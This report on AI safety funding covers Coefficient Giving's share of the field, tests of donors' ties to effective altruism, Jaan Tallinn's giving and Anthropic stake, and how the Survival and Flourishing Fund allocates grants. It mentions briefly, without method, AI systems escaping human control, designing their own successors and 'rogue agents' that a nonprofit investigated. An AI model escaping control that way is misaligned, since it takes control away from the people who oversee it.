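# AI safety donors beyond Coefficient Giving and their ties to effective altruism

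## What it means for a donor to be inside the effective altruist network

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Companies and governments fund some of this work, and philanthropy funds much of the rest, including many of the groups that examine AI companies from outside. For most of the field's history, one funder has supplied the bulk of the philanthropic money.

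Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Other large donors have since come forward, including Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and the founders and staff of the AI company Anthropic, who have promised to give away a large part of their shares. Whether these donors bring AI safety independent funding or more money from the same social circles depends partly on what counts as being inside those circles.

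### The movement and its largest funder

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded effective altruism's central organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, at Oxford in 2012. Effective altruists draw on Peter Singer's arguments about the duty to help distant strangers, and they think some causes are better choices than others. They often compare causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further money would help). Malaria nets do well by this standard, as did AI risk in the mid-2010s, when hardly anyone funded work on it. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the probability looked low but the outcome was so large that it justified attention.

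Coefficient began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It became a separate organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history it worked as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It changed its name partly because it wanted to serve other donors too, and it turned its grant programmes into funds that outsiders can join. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism itself. Its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on track to exceed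 $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it and Good Ventures were "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked others to correct its blind spots. It gave no percentage, but the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list kept by the small grantmaking platform Manifund, allows a rough estimate. The listed funders gave about $566 million in 2025, of which Coefficient gave $409 million, or 72 percent. Their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, of which Coefficient accounts for $1 billion, or 54 percent.

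Neither percentage is very reliable. Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money appears twice, because one funder gives through another. The $409 million also includes a general fund for catastrophic risks. The drop to 54 percent assumes that new funders will spend as much as Manifund expects. One of them, the OpenAI Foundation, is the second-largest entry for 2026 at $250 million, but it had published no list of AI safety grants by the start of November.

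Coefficient gave reasons why its own dominance is a problem. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient's staff would like to see made, possibly including grants to some conservative groups working on AI policy. A right-of-centre group also benefits more from a recognisably right-of-centre funder, and a group working on European policy from a European one. Coefficient has also made mistakes. It wrote that it had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and that it was glad the smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

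Outside donations also let grantees accept more from Coefficient. Many of its main grantees want no more than a minority of their income from any single source. If a group caps one donor at a share *c* of its budget, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars from that donor. That is one dollar at a cap of one half, and 25 cents at a cap of one fifth, which is the limit on Coefficient's and Good Ventures' support for GiveWell's operating costs. Coefficient estimated that, for all these reasons together, it could typically point outside donors to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. The mechanism is real, but the estimate deserves some discount because it comes from an appeal for donors.

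### Why people dispute who belongs

Effective altruism has no membership list. An effective altruist can give a tenth of their income to malaria charities for years without meeting another one, while someone who rejects the name can work at organisations the movement founded, take advice from its grantmakers, and have friends in it.

Rejecting the effective altruist label became much more common after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known advocates and biggest donors, and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a post on the movement's online forum, attributes the habit of calling oneself merely "EA adjacent" to that collapse. Readers who replied offered other explanations. One had already dropped the label because the movement's leaders disappointed them.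 Another thought people avoid it because declaring an allegiance makes their judgment look biased. Several pointed out that outsiders tend to judge everyone in the movement by one faction. Another explanation was specific to Anthropic, whose staff have already answered a question that many effective altruists consider open, namely whether anyone should be building such powerful AI.

These explanations have different consequences for a donor's independence. Someone who drops the label to protect a career may keep all the same friends and advisers, while someone who drops it over a real disagreement about AI might fund different things, but the two look alike from outside. Some people in the field have publicly kept the label. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* (2025) that he still identified as an effective altruist and not as "EA adjacent". Others, such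 as Berger, hold a middle position. He told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage at this point" and that many of his staff come from outside the movement, but added that Coefficient still funds much of the movement's infrastructure.

It makes more sense to ask how a donor is connected to the effective altruist network than whether the donor identifies as an effective altruist. The network consists of the people and organisations linked by the community's jobs, boards, events, advice, friendships and grants, whether or not they use the name. A donor's ties to it can be close or loose.

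### Five tests

Five kinds of evidence help show whether a donor is inside the effective altruist network: self-description, personal ties, who chooses the grants, who receives them, and where the wealth comes from.

A donor's self-description is the easiest evidence of a tie to check, but also the easiest for the donor to control. Using the effective altruist label, or signing the Giving What We Can pledge to donate at least 10 percent of income, is good evidence of a tie, because donors have had little to gain from claiming one since FTX collapsed in 2022. Denial is weaker evidence, for the reasons above. Stock (2026), in *Effective Altruism's big payday*, an opinion piece hostile to the movement, notes that several of Anthropic's leaders have historical and personal ties to it, while the chief executive, Dario Amodei, denies any current affiliation. Both statements can be true. A denial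 would count for more if it dated from before the FTX collapse, or if the donor had disputed the movement's ideas at some length. Even a sincere answer doesn't show whom the donor consults before making a grant.

Personal ties include marriages, friendships, board seats, past employers and conference attendance. Joe Carlsmith, for instance, joined Open Philanthropy full-time at the beginning of 2019 and left for Anthropic in the autumn of 2025, as he recounts in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Because of moves like this, people at Anthropic, whose staff are about to become donors, already know the field's main grantmakers. It would be evidence against a tie if a donor and their advisers came to AI risk through a university department, a government post or another industry.

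Such connections are limited evidence of influence, since a donor may know people in the network without taking their advice. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But that is well under 1 percent of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed by November. Transformer, a news outlet on AI, discloses in the same article that Coefficient is its primary funder, which gives some indication of how far the network reaches.

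A donor's independence from the network depends most on who chooses the grants, because that is where a social tie can turn into a decision about money. Good Ventures is the clearest case. It has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, and relies on Coefficient. A donor who leaves decisions to Coefficient, or to a panel of evaluators drawn from the community, adopts the network's judgement whatever the donor's own views. A donor who recruits staff separately or regularly overrules advisers does so less. But formal authority can overstate or understate the network's influence. Good Ventures turns down some of the grants that Coefficient's staff favour, and staff with no history in the movement may still read the same reports and consult the same dozen experts as people inside it. Berger's example of an outsider on his team was a vaccine developer,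 so it doesn't show who picks the AI grants.

A donor's choice of grantees is the test that most resembles hard data, and probably the one that people misuse most. FAR.AI, a research group that works on making AI systems trustworthy, named its principal supporters for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. They were Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which mainly distributes Tallinn's money), Schmidt Sciences, a Georgetown University research centre and an industry-backed safety fund. Schmidt Sciences is funded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. A shared grantee does not place the Schmidts in the effective altruist network. Two funders may back the same group because it does good work, or because few groups in the field can absorb a large grant.

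When one funder is this large, other donors will share many of its grantees by chance. Suppose it already supports 70 of a field's 100 credible groups. A newcomer who picked ten of the 100 at random would share seven grantees with it on average. The amount of overlap also depends on whose giving it is measured against. A donor who gives $10 million, all of it to Coefficient's grantees, has an overlap of 100 percent, while a $1 billion funder that gave $10 million to those same groups has an overlap of 1 percent with that donor. Counting funders also hides their relative size. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, an entry in an online grants database, lists a single Coefficient grant to FAR.AI of $28.7 million over three years, dated September 2025. If FAR.AI's total of "over $30 million" includes the whole of that grant, most of the money came from one of its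 five principal supporters. A donor's record with groups that Coefficient knows well and does not support is more telling than overlap, although effective altruists also disagree among themselves.

Finally, the source of a donor's wealth bears more on incentives than on friendships. Money from a company that people in the network founded, financed or staffed suggests a tie, and may also give the donor a stake in what grantees find out about that company. Money from an unrelated business suggests distance, but the source of the money doesn't show whose judgement the donor trusts. Moskovitz, the movement's largest funder, made his fortune at Facebook and would count as an outsider on this test alone (he and Tuna also invested early in Anthropic).

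### How donor-advised funds hide who funds whom

The test of recipients requires knowing who gave what to whom, and some of the newest money will move through donor-advised funds, which make this hard to find out. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity, called the sponsor. Suppose an employee of an AI company puts $1 million of shares into one. The gift is irrevocable, and under American law the employee can claim a tax deduction for that year. The sponsor owns the shares and usually sells them and invests the proceeds. Months or years later, the employee recommends grants to other charities. The sponsor makes the final decision, but it rarely refuses to pay a legitimate charity. Pollard reports that Anthropic works with sponsors such as Daffy, which spare donors from having to run a foundation.

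American law requires a private foundation to spend at least a set fraction of its assets every year and to make its tax returns public, as AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out. Those returns list each grant. Individual donor-advised accounts have no such yearly minimum. Their sponsor files a return that names the charities it has paid, but the return doesn't link those grants to individual account holders. An outsider can learn that a sponsor sent $400,000 to a group that tests AI models, but not which of several thousand account holders recommended it. The return would look the same whether one person recommended the full amount or ten employees of one company each recommended $40,000. The grantee may know the donors' names, unless they chose to stay anonymous, but it has no duty to publish them.

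Many people use these accounts for ordinary reasons, such as taxes or a wish to avoid fundraisers. Whatever the reason, any estimate of overlap between funders covers only the donors who publish their grants, and these are mostly institutions. Coefficient's fund pages also list only those contributors who agree to be named. At the start of November 2026, Manifund found that Coefficient's public grants database still lacked the $160 million grant it had announced in July for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That was Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date.

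### Three things that "diversifying" can mean

People who call for a more diverse funding base often treat three aims as one. The first is to have more donors, so that no grantee depends on a single funder. The second is to have more independent judgement, so that a good idea rejected by one set of evaluators can be considered by another. The third is to rely less on one source of wealth, so that a single crash does not wipe out every donor's funds at once. A field can add donors without making progress on the other two aims.

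A hypothetical field receives $100 million a year. Donor A gives $80 million on the advice of one organisation, and ten small donors give $2 million each and choose for themselves. Five new donors then arrive with $20 million each. They might all hire A's adviser, or each might form a separate view.

| | Before | New donors use A's adviser | New donors judge separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of donors | 11 | 16 | 16 |
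| Total giving | $100m | $200m | $200m |
| Largest donor's share | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Share that A's adviser directs | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Money open to a group the adviser rejects | $20m | $20m | $120m |

In the middle column, the adviser directs more of the money than before, and a group it turns down still has the same $20 million to apply for, even though the field has five more donors and the largest donor's share has halved.

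Coefficient's appeal for more funders runs into this difficulty. In October 2025 its partnerships team was advising more than 20 individual donors to AI safety, and it offered to build grant portfolios for others. That helps with the first aim, but it helps with the second only so far as those donors reject or replace the advice. Transformer made the same objection, arguing that new donors can correct the blind spots only if they do not outsource their decisions to Coefficient. Coefficient seems aware of this. It said that it usually advises AI safety donors on their independent giving instead of pooling their money, and it welcomed advisers that work separately from it. Tuna has also said, in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), that most of Coefficient's funding partners do not belong to the effective altruism community. But those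 partners had by then given mostly to global health, so her remark is weak evidence about donors to AI safety.

A newcomer with a demanding job and $20 million to give will probably choose better grants with help from people who have spent ten years in the field than alone. In the same Chronicle of Philanthropy article, Anna McKelvey, who joined a Coefficient-backed effort against lead poisoning, said that giving through such groups saved her from competing for staff and repeating work others had already done. Judging grants independently takes time and leads to some bad grants, but it is worthwhile when the experienced adviser is wrong in a way that it cannot see, as Coefficient says it was for a while about technical research.

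The third aim can fail even where the second succeeds. Suppose the five new donors in the table judge separately but all hold their wealth in shares of one AI company. If the share price halves and they cut their giving in proportion, the field loses $50 million, a quarter of its budget. Stan (2026) raises this worry about the real field in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, arguing that if new philanthropy depends on AI companies' stock market listings, so does the money for outside scrutiny of those companies.

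## Jaan Tallinn: his route into AI safety and his ties to effective altruism

Jaan Tallinn began funding AI safety with money he made at Skype, roughly a decade before he became a part-owner of Anthropic in 2021, and he still holds that stake. Donors who learned about AI safety from effective altruism probably also picked up the movement's opinions about whom to fund, but someone who took up the subject before the movement existed may have formed his own view of it.

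### From Skype to AI risk

Tallinn co-founded the file-sharing service Kazaa, then used similar technology to help build Skype as one of its first engineers, according to Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*. He came across AI risk on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky was then writing. Yudkowsky had founded the Singularity Institute, a small Californian non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Tallinn was persuaded by an argument that dates back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better successor, which can do the same, and after enough rounds people may no longer be able to stop the process. In 2018 Tallinn still thought that an accident in an AI laboratory could start such a process, but by then he also took seriously a slower danger,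 in which people stop being the best planners on the planet.

Tallinn was a sceptic at first. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* dates his change of mind to March 2009, when he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a restaurant in San Francisco airport. Kahn instead traces his concern to his early investment in the London AI company DeepMind, but DeepMind did not exist until 2010. Tallinn has said that he approaches an argument as a programmer would, by looking for a bug, and that if he can't find one he gives the conclusion some probability.

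| Year | Tallinn | Effective altruism |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Meets Yudkowsky in March | Toby Ord and William MacAskill launch the Giving What We Can pledge in November |
| 2012 | Co-founds the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge | Centre for Effective Altruism starts at Oxford |
| 2014 | Co-founds the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts | Coefficient's earliest grants |
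| 2017 | Starts to scale up his giving | Coefficient, then Open Philanthropy, separates from GiveWell |
| 2018 | Gives an interview at the movement's main conference | |

Tallinn did not come to AI risk through effective altruism. Even Giving What We Can, which started eight months after he met with Yudkowsky, initially focused on global poverty.

His Cambridge co-founders also came from elsewhere. Huw Price was a philosopher, and Martin Rees was an astronomer and member of the House of Lords. Tallinn contributed his reputation as well as money. Price wrote in the New York Times that he had heard the arguments about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) many times, but began to take them seriously only after someone known for practical work in software did. Tallinn has said he deliberately lends his name to arguments he thinks are true but people would otherwise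 dismiss.

Tallinn's early start in AI safety is weaker evidence of his independence from effective altruism than it looks, because many of the people he met through it later worked in the effective altruist network. MIRI introduced him to Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran MIRI, moved to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn also gave to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre run by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on superintelligent machines shaped how effective altruists thought about AI.

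### What he has given

By 2018, Tallinn had supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects over about ten years. He gave seed money to capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, and gave more if they stayed in the field and became productive. In 2017 he decided to give faster. He thought it quite likely that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case maximising his wealth before then would be pointless.

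Tallinn turned to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that helps research institutes with their administration, to handle the larger sums. In 2018 he said that he could not easily give the Initiative more because his share of its budget would become too large, a problem that Coefficient's grantees also have with Coefficient. He hoped other donors would join him.

In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn committed in 2020 to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, each year from 2020 through 2024, calculated at that year's lowest price. In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so his minimum was $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* records $22 million in "endpoint grants", his term for money that reaches its final recipient. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, so his minimum was $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's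 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million, plus $2 million for administration and for software to support his philanthropy.

The formula is less demanding than it sounds. If ether doubles after its low point, Tallinn can meet a pledge of 20,000 coins, valued at the low, by selling 10,000 at the higher price. But he exceeded the minimum by about half in 2021 and by a fifth in 2024. The arithmetic is public, so anyone can check whether he met the pledge, which few donors allow. The pledge also tied his minimum to the price of ether, though not to the fortunes of any AI company.

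The pledge ran through 2024. Tallinn reported over $4 million in further grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant recommendations for most of his giving. Longterm Wiki estimates his lifetime giving to AI safety at more than $150 million through 2025. He gave $51 million in 2024, not all of it for AI, and that total was a little under a third of what Coefficient committed to AI safety that year.

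According to Kahn, Tallinn gave the London company Faculty AI 350 ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoin in March 2020, together worth about $750,000 when he gave them. His investment company already owned just under 9 percent of Faculty. The gifts funded work on bias, privacy and transparency in existing AI systems, subjects that people worried about human extinction tended to leave to others. Tallinn funded this work with extinction in mind, because tools that explain a medical AI's decisions might one day help people understand the intentions of a machine smarter than they are.

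How much more he could give is hard to say. Kahn cited a 2019 estimate of his net worth at $900 million, most of which he kept in cryptocurrency. Longterm Wiki's current guess is between $3 billion and $10 billion or more. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*, gave a reported figure of about $18 billion for his Anthropic stake alone, which should be treated as a rumour until a filing or Tallinn confirms it. If it is right, his 2024 giving was less than 0.3 percent of what those shares are now worth. The comparison is a little unfair, since he could not easily have sold them before Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026.

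Tallinn does not seem to have a plan for the money. When a reader of the 2024 overview asked whether he had an end game, given how soon he expects powerful AI, he apparently replied that he had none. He wrote that his estimates of the timing were too uncertain, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was not obvious what to spend it on. This is much less urgent than in 2018, and suggests that a lack of good places to give now limits his donations as much as his willingness to give does.

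### Investing in the companies he fears

Tallinn has invested more than $100 million in more than 100 start-ups, according to Semafor. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". The idea is that an AI company will raise the money anyway, so if a worried investor takes part of a funding round that an indifferent one would have filled, the company has the same amount to spend but some of its owners will press it to be careful.

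In 2018 Tallinn sounded doubtful about companies as a route to AI safety. He said that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other, and he supported non-profits almost exclusively. He also thought that companies that planned to do fundamental AI research and then turn it into a commercial advantage almost never succeeded.

Three years later he led the first large funding round of just such a company. Anthropic raised $124 million in that round, known as its Series A. Accounts differ on who made the approach. Semafor reported that Tallinn heard Amodei was leaving OpenAI and contacted him immediately, while Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes article, has Amodei looking for investors in early 2021 and turning to Tallinn among others. Both could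 be true of different conversations. In any case they were not strangers, since Tallinn had met Amodei regularly at OpenAI. (Kahn lists Tallinn as an early backer of OpenAI too, but Semafor found that he had offered to pay for its safety research and in the end put no money in.)

Tallinn himself raised the main objection to his Anthropic investment. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was welcome but that "this is proliferation", because another strong competitor might make everyone move faster. His displacement argument answers this objection only if other investors would have filled the round without him, in which case he gained some influence without speeding up the race. If they would have hesitated without a lead investor, he helped create a competitor that might otherwise have started later or smaller. Anthropic had other wealthy backers in the same round and Google invested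 $300 million within two years, so it would probably have found the money. But a lead investor matters more to a new company than to an established one, so the argument is weaker for Anthropic than for most of his portfolio.

Tallinn also wanted his funding to give him influence over AI companies, and he thinks that he failed. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, but Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor, complaining about people who are concerned in private but avoid acting on it in public. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the laboratories, but he was not sure that it, or anyone, should be building such systems. He wanted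 governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

His position has since hardened. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he told the BBC he expected human extinction within a few years if AI escapes human control. He called for a halt to the training of new models but would let existing ones stay in use. He welcomed the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction. In International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years,'* (2026), he warns of AI systems that develop their own successors, the argument he read on *Overcoming Bias* before 2009. He still invests in start-ups. Tech.eu's *Anthropic backer Jaan Tallinn backs Sequent* (2026) announced his investment in the company, which will begin with blockchain smart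 contracts, programs that carry out agreements automatically.

Another worry is that the groups Tallinn funds may wonder how hard to criticise Anthropic, even if he is sincerely willing to lose money, because his fortune now rises with the company's. He pays for some of the best-known warnings about AI companies. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about a dangerous race between AI developers, thanked him under his 2024 overview for helping it get started. His statements give little sign that the shares have softened his views, since a ban on training new models could cost him a great deal. Sceptics quoted in the BBC's coverage reply that calls for rules can protect the companies already in the lead, and a freeze that left today's models on sale might do so.

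### Self-description and personal ties

At Effective Altruism Global in San Francisco in 2018, Tallinn answered questions on stage about his giving. The organisers' introduction to the transcript describes him as an effective altruist of many years, and his own remarks fit that description fairly well. He named the growth of the movement when asked what had gone well since 2010. Although he had been in the field for longer than 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that MacAskill co-founded, had existed, he referred new donors to it for advice on where to give and said that any advice of his own would be "strictly inferior".

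The interview took place four years before FTX collapsed and in front of a friendly audience, so it is weaker evidence than the same remarks would be today. Semafor wrote in 2023 that Tallinn and Amodei both believe in effective altruism. It did not quote either man saying so, and Amodei now denies any affiliation, so the description may have been imprecise. Tallinn's post about his 2024 giving doesn't mention the movement. In a discussion of his 2021 giving, he wrote about "longtermist interventions", a term effective altruists use for efforts to improve the distant future, which shows familiarity with the movement more than membership in it. Judging by his own statements, Tallinn seems to be a sympathiser who was openly comfortable in the movement in 2018 and has said little about it since.

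Tallinn's personal ties to effective altruism are much clearer. When he invested in Anthropic, he declined a board seat and looked for someone to represent his worries there. He argued for Muehlhauser, who by then worked at Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder.

His fellow investors are weaker evidence of ties to effective altruism. The EA Forum's entry on Anthropic lists Dustin Moskovitz among the Series A investors, but also Eric Schmidt. Sam Bankman-Fried then led the company's $580 million Series B, in which Tallinn also invested, as did Bankman-Fried's colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. People often invest alongside strangers, although in 2021 few investors outside these circles had heard of Anthropic.

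Tallinn also has connections that did not come through effective altruism. Longterm Wiki lists him on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, as well as on the United Nations' AI Advisory Body and the Board of Sponsors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock. The UN and *Bulletin* roles have put him in touch with diplomats and nuclear experts whom most AI safety donors never meet. These connections would be stronger evidence of his independence if he had asked any of those people to choose his grants or to speak for him at Anthropic.

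## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: who chooses its grants and who receives them

Most of Tallinn's recent giving has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which asks a changing panel of evaluators how they would spend his money. Tallinn helps choose the panel, decides how much to trust each member and can change the result. The people on the panel and the groups they fund are better evidence of his ties to effective altruism than his own statements about it.

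### From the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to SFF

SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), the non-profit that Tallinn turned to when he increased his giving in 2017. The mathematician Andrew Critch founded BERI that year, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Critch had worked at MIRI and helped start the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clearer thinking. Both organizations belong to the rationalist community, which formed around Yudkowsky's online essays about reasoning and AI. Rationalists share many friends, events and employers with effective altruists, though some rationalists reject effective altruism's ethics.

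Effective altruists gave BERI money almost at once. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools effective altruists' donations, gave it $14,838, according to the fund's *March 2017* (2017). Critch had asked for $50,000. By July 2022 BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, $1.6 million from SFF and $100,000 from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Open Philanthropy made one of its grants, for $150,000, to help BERI set up new collaborations with researchers.

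BERI later decided to let separate teams distribute Tallinn's donations. Critch, who had been central to making the grants, oversaw the handover and was likely to stay on as an independent adviser to Tallinn. SFF distributed $2.01 million in its first round at the end of 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

SFF organises grant recommendations, and the donors then pay the charities. Some earlier rounds had several funders, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, but Tallinn was the only funder in the main rounds of 2024 and 2025.

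### How the S-process works

SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". Organisations apply through a single form, and applications go first to "speculators" chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. A speculator can approve an advance called a speculation grant, which guarantees that the panel will consider the applicant. SFF says more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Panel members can also add applicants directly, but rarely do. So people Tallinn trusts, some of them anonymous, narrow the field before the panel begins.

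SFF calls the panel members recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, was one in the second half of 2021 and later described how Tallinn chose them. Tallinn invited people he thought would do well, then made the final selection partly at random and partly by rules of thumb, such as including a range of views and a mix of new and returning members. The recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and voted on them. Anyone with a conflict involving a group could answer questions about it but could not give it money.

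In Mowshowitz's round, each recommender entered three things for each applicant, rather than a vote or a score: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between those two points. If the curve is a straight line from *v* at the first dollar to zero at *L*, the next dollar to an applicant that already has *x* dollars is worth *v*(1 − *x*/*L*). For example, if a group could use $400,000 and already has $200,000, its next dollar is worth half as much as its first. Only a recommender's relative values matter, so multiplying them all by ten gains the recommender nothing.

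Mowshowitz noticed that these curves reward applicants for asking for a lot. Suppose a group can use exactly $200,000. A recommender who enters that figure as *L* gives the last few thousand dollars a value close to zero, so that money will probably go elsewhere and leave the group short. If the group can describe a plausible use for $400,000, the recommender can enter the larger figure, and the group has a much better chance of getting the $200,000 it needs.

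The recommenders then meet several times, debate the applicants they disagree about most, and revise their curves until a deadline. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves showing how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. A computer then allocates the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in 2021. At each step, it picks the recommender the funder currently values most and uses that recommender's curves to give the money to the applicant with the highest value. Because that applicant now has more money, all the recommenders value its next dollar less, and the computer repeats the step.

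Suppose Tallinn has $120,000 to give and trusts two recommenders, Maria and Tom, equally, so each directs $60,000. A university lab, a policy group and a lone theorist have applied. All the curves are straight lines that fall by 1 for every $10,000 an applicant receives.

| Applicant | Maria's value for the first dollar | Tom's value for the first dollar | Grant if each directs $60,000 | Grant if Maria directs $90,000 and Tom $30,000 |
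|---|---|---|---|---|
| University lab | 10 | 4 | $40,000 | $55,000 |
| Policy group | 8 | 4 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Lone theorist | 0 | 10 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

Maria funds only the lab until it has $20,000. At that point she values its next dollar at 8, the same as the policy group's first, so she splits her remaining $40,000 between them. Tom gives all $60,000 of his money to the theorist. The value he places on the theorist's next dollar falls from 10 to 4 as he spends, but he never values a dollar to either of the other applicants more highly. The theorist ends up with the largest grant, although Maria thinks the work is worthless. A committee that averaged their values would rank the theorist last, with 5 against the lab's 7 and the policy group's 6. If it then filled the highest-ranked request first, the lab would get the full $100,000 Maria thinks it can use, the policy group would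 get the remaining $20,000, and the theorist would get nothing.

The last column shows the funder's power. By trusting Maria more, he halves the theorist's grant without expressing any opinion about the theorist.

SFF designed the process to favor grants that at least one recommender is excited about over grants that everybody finds acceptable. A recommender who objects to a grant can only disendorse it publicly, which SFF marks with an asterisk. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio, even though at least two recommenders disendorsed the grant. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows two disendorsements of a $119,000 grant to the Charter Cities Institute, which promotes new cities with their own rules.

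SFF has since added a simulated recommender as a small counterweight. It uses the average of all the real recommenders' curves, and it directed $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in 2025.

Tallinn can also make final adjustments to the amounts and fund groups that the process did not endorse. SFF publishes the amounts after his adjustments, so outsiders cannot see how often he disagreed with the panel. Tallinn delegates less than Good Ventures does, at least on paper, because he sets the weights himself.

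### The recommenders and their ties

SFF used twelve recommenders in each of its 2024 and 2025 rounds. Six stayed anonymous in 2024 and three in 2025. SFF published the others' names without affiliations, but most of those named are well known in the field.

| Recommender | Round and track | Background and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 2024, Main | Writes *Astral Codex Ten*, one of the most widely read rationalist blogs |
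| Benjamin Todd | 2024, Main | Co-founded 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation |
| Deger Turan | 2024, Main | Runs the forecasting platform Metaculus |
| Malo Bourgon | 2025, Main | Chief executive of MIRI |
| Nate Soares | 2025, Main | President of MIRI |
| Nathan Labenz | 2025, Main | Entrepreneur and host of an AI podcast; no prominent tie |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | 2025, Main | Early director of the Cambridge centre that Tallinn co-founded |
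| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2024 and 2025, Freedom | Rationalist blogger who says he is not an effective altruist |
| Nell Watson | 2024 and 2025, Freedom | Works on AI ethics and technical standards; no prominent tie |
| Irene Solaiman | 2024 and 2025, Fairness | AI policy researcher at the company Hugging Face; no prominent tie |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | 2025, Fairness | Philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University; no prominent tie |
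| Bálint Gyevnár | 2025, Fairness | AI researcher who has written with Kasirzadeh; no prominent tie |

Of the seven named recommenders on the Main Track, only Todd helped found an organisation that is openly part of effective altruism. But Alexander, Bourgon and Soares are prominent rationalists, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran an institution that Tallinn started. Most of them probably know one another, and many probably also know Coefficient's staff.

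They do not all agree with Coefficient, though. MIRI has long held that current methods for making advanced AI safe will probably fail, and it campaigns for an international halt to developing more powerful systems. A panel with two of its leaders will judge a proposal for technical safety research differently from a panel of Coefficient's staff. SFF's Main Track is socially close to the effective altruist network, but in 2025 it gave unusual weight to people on the pessimistic side of the field's main disagreement.

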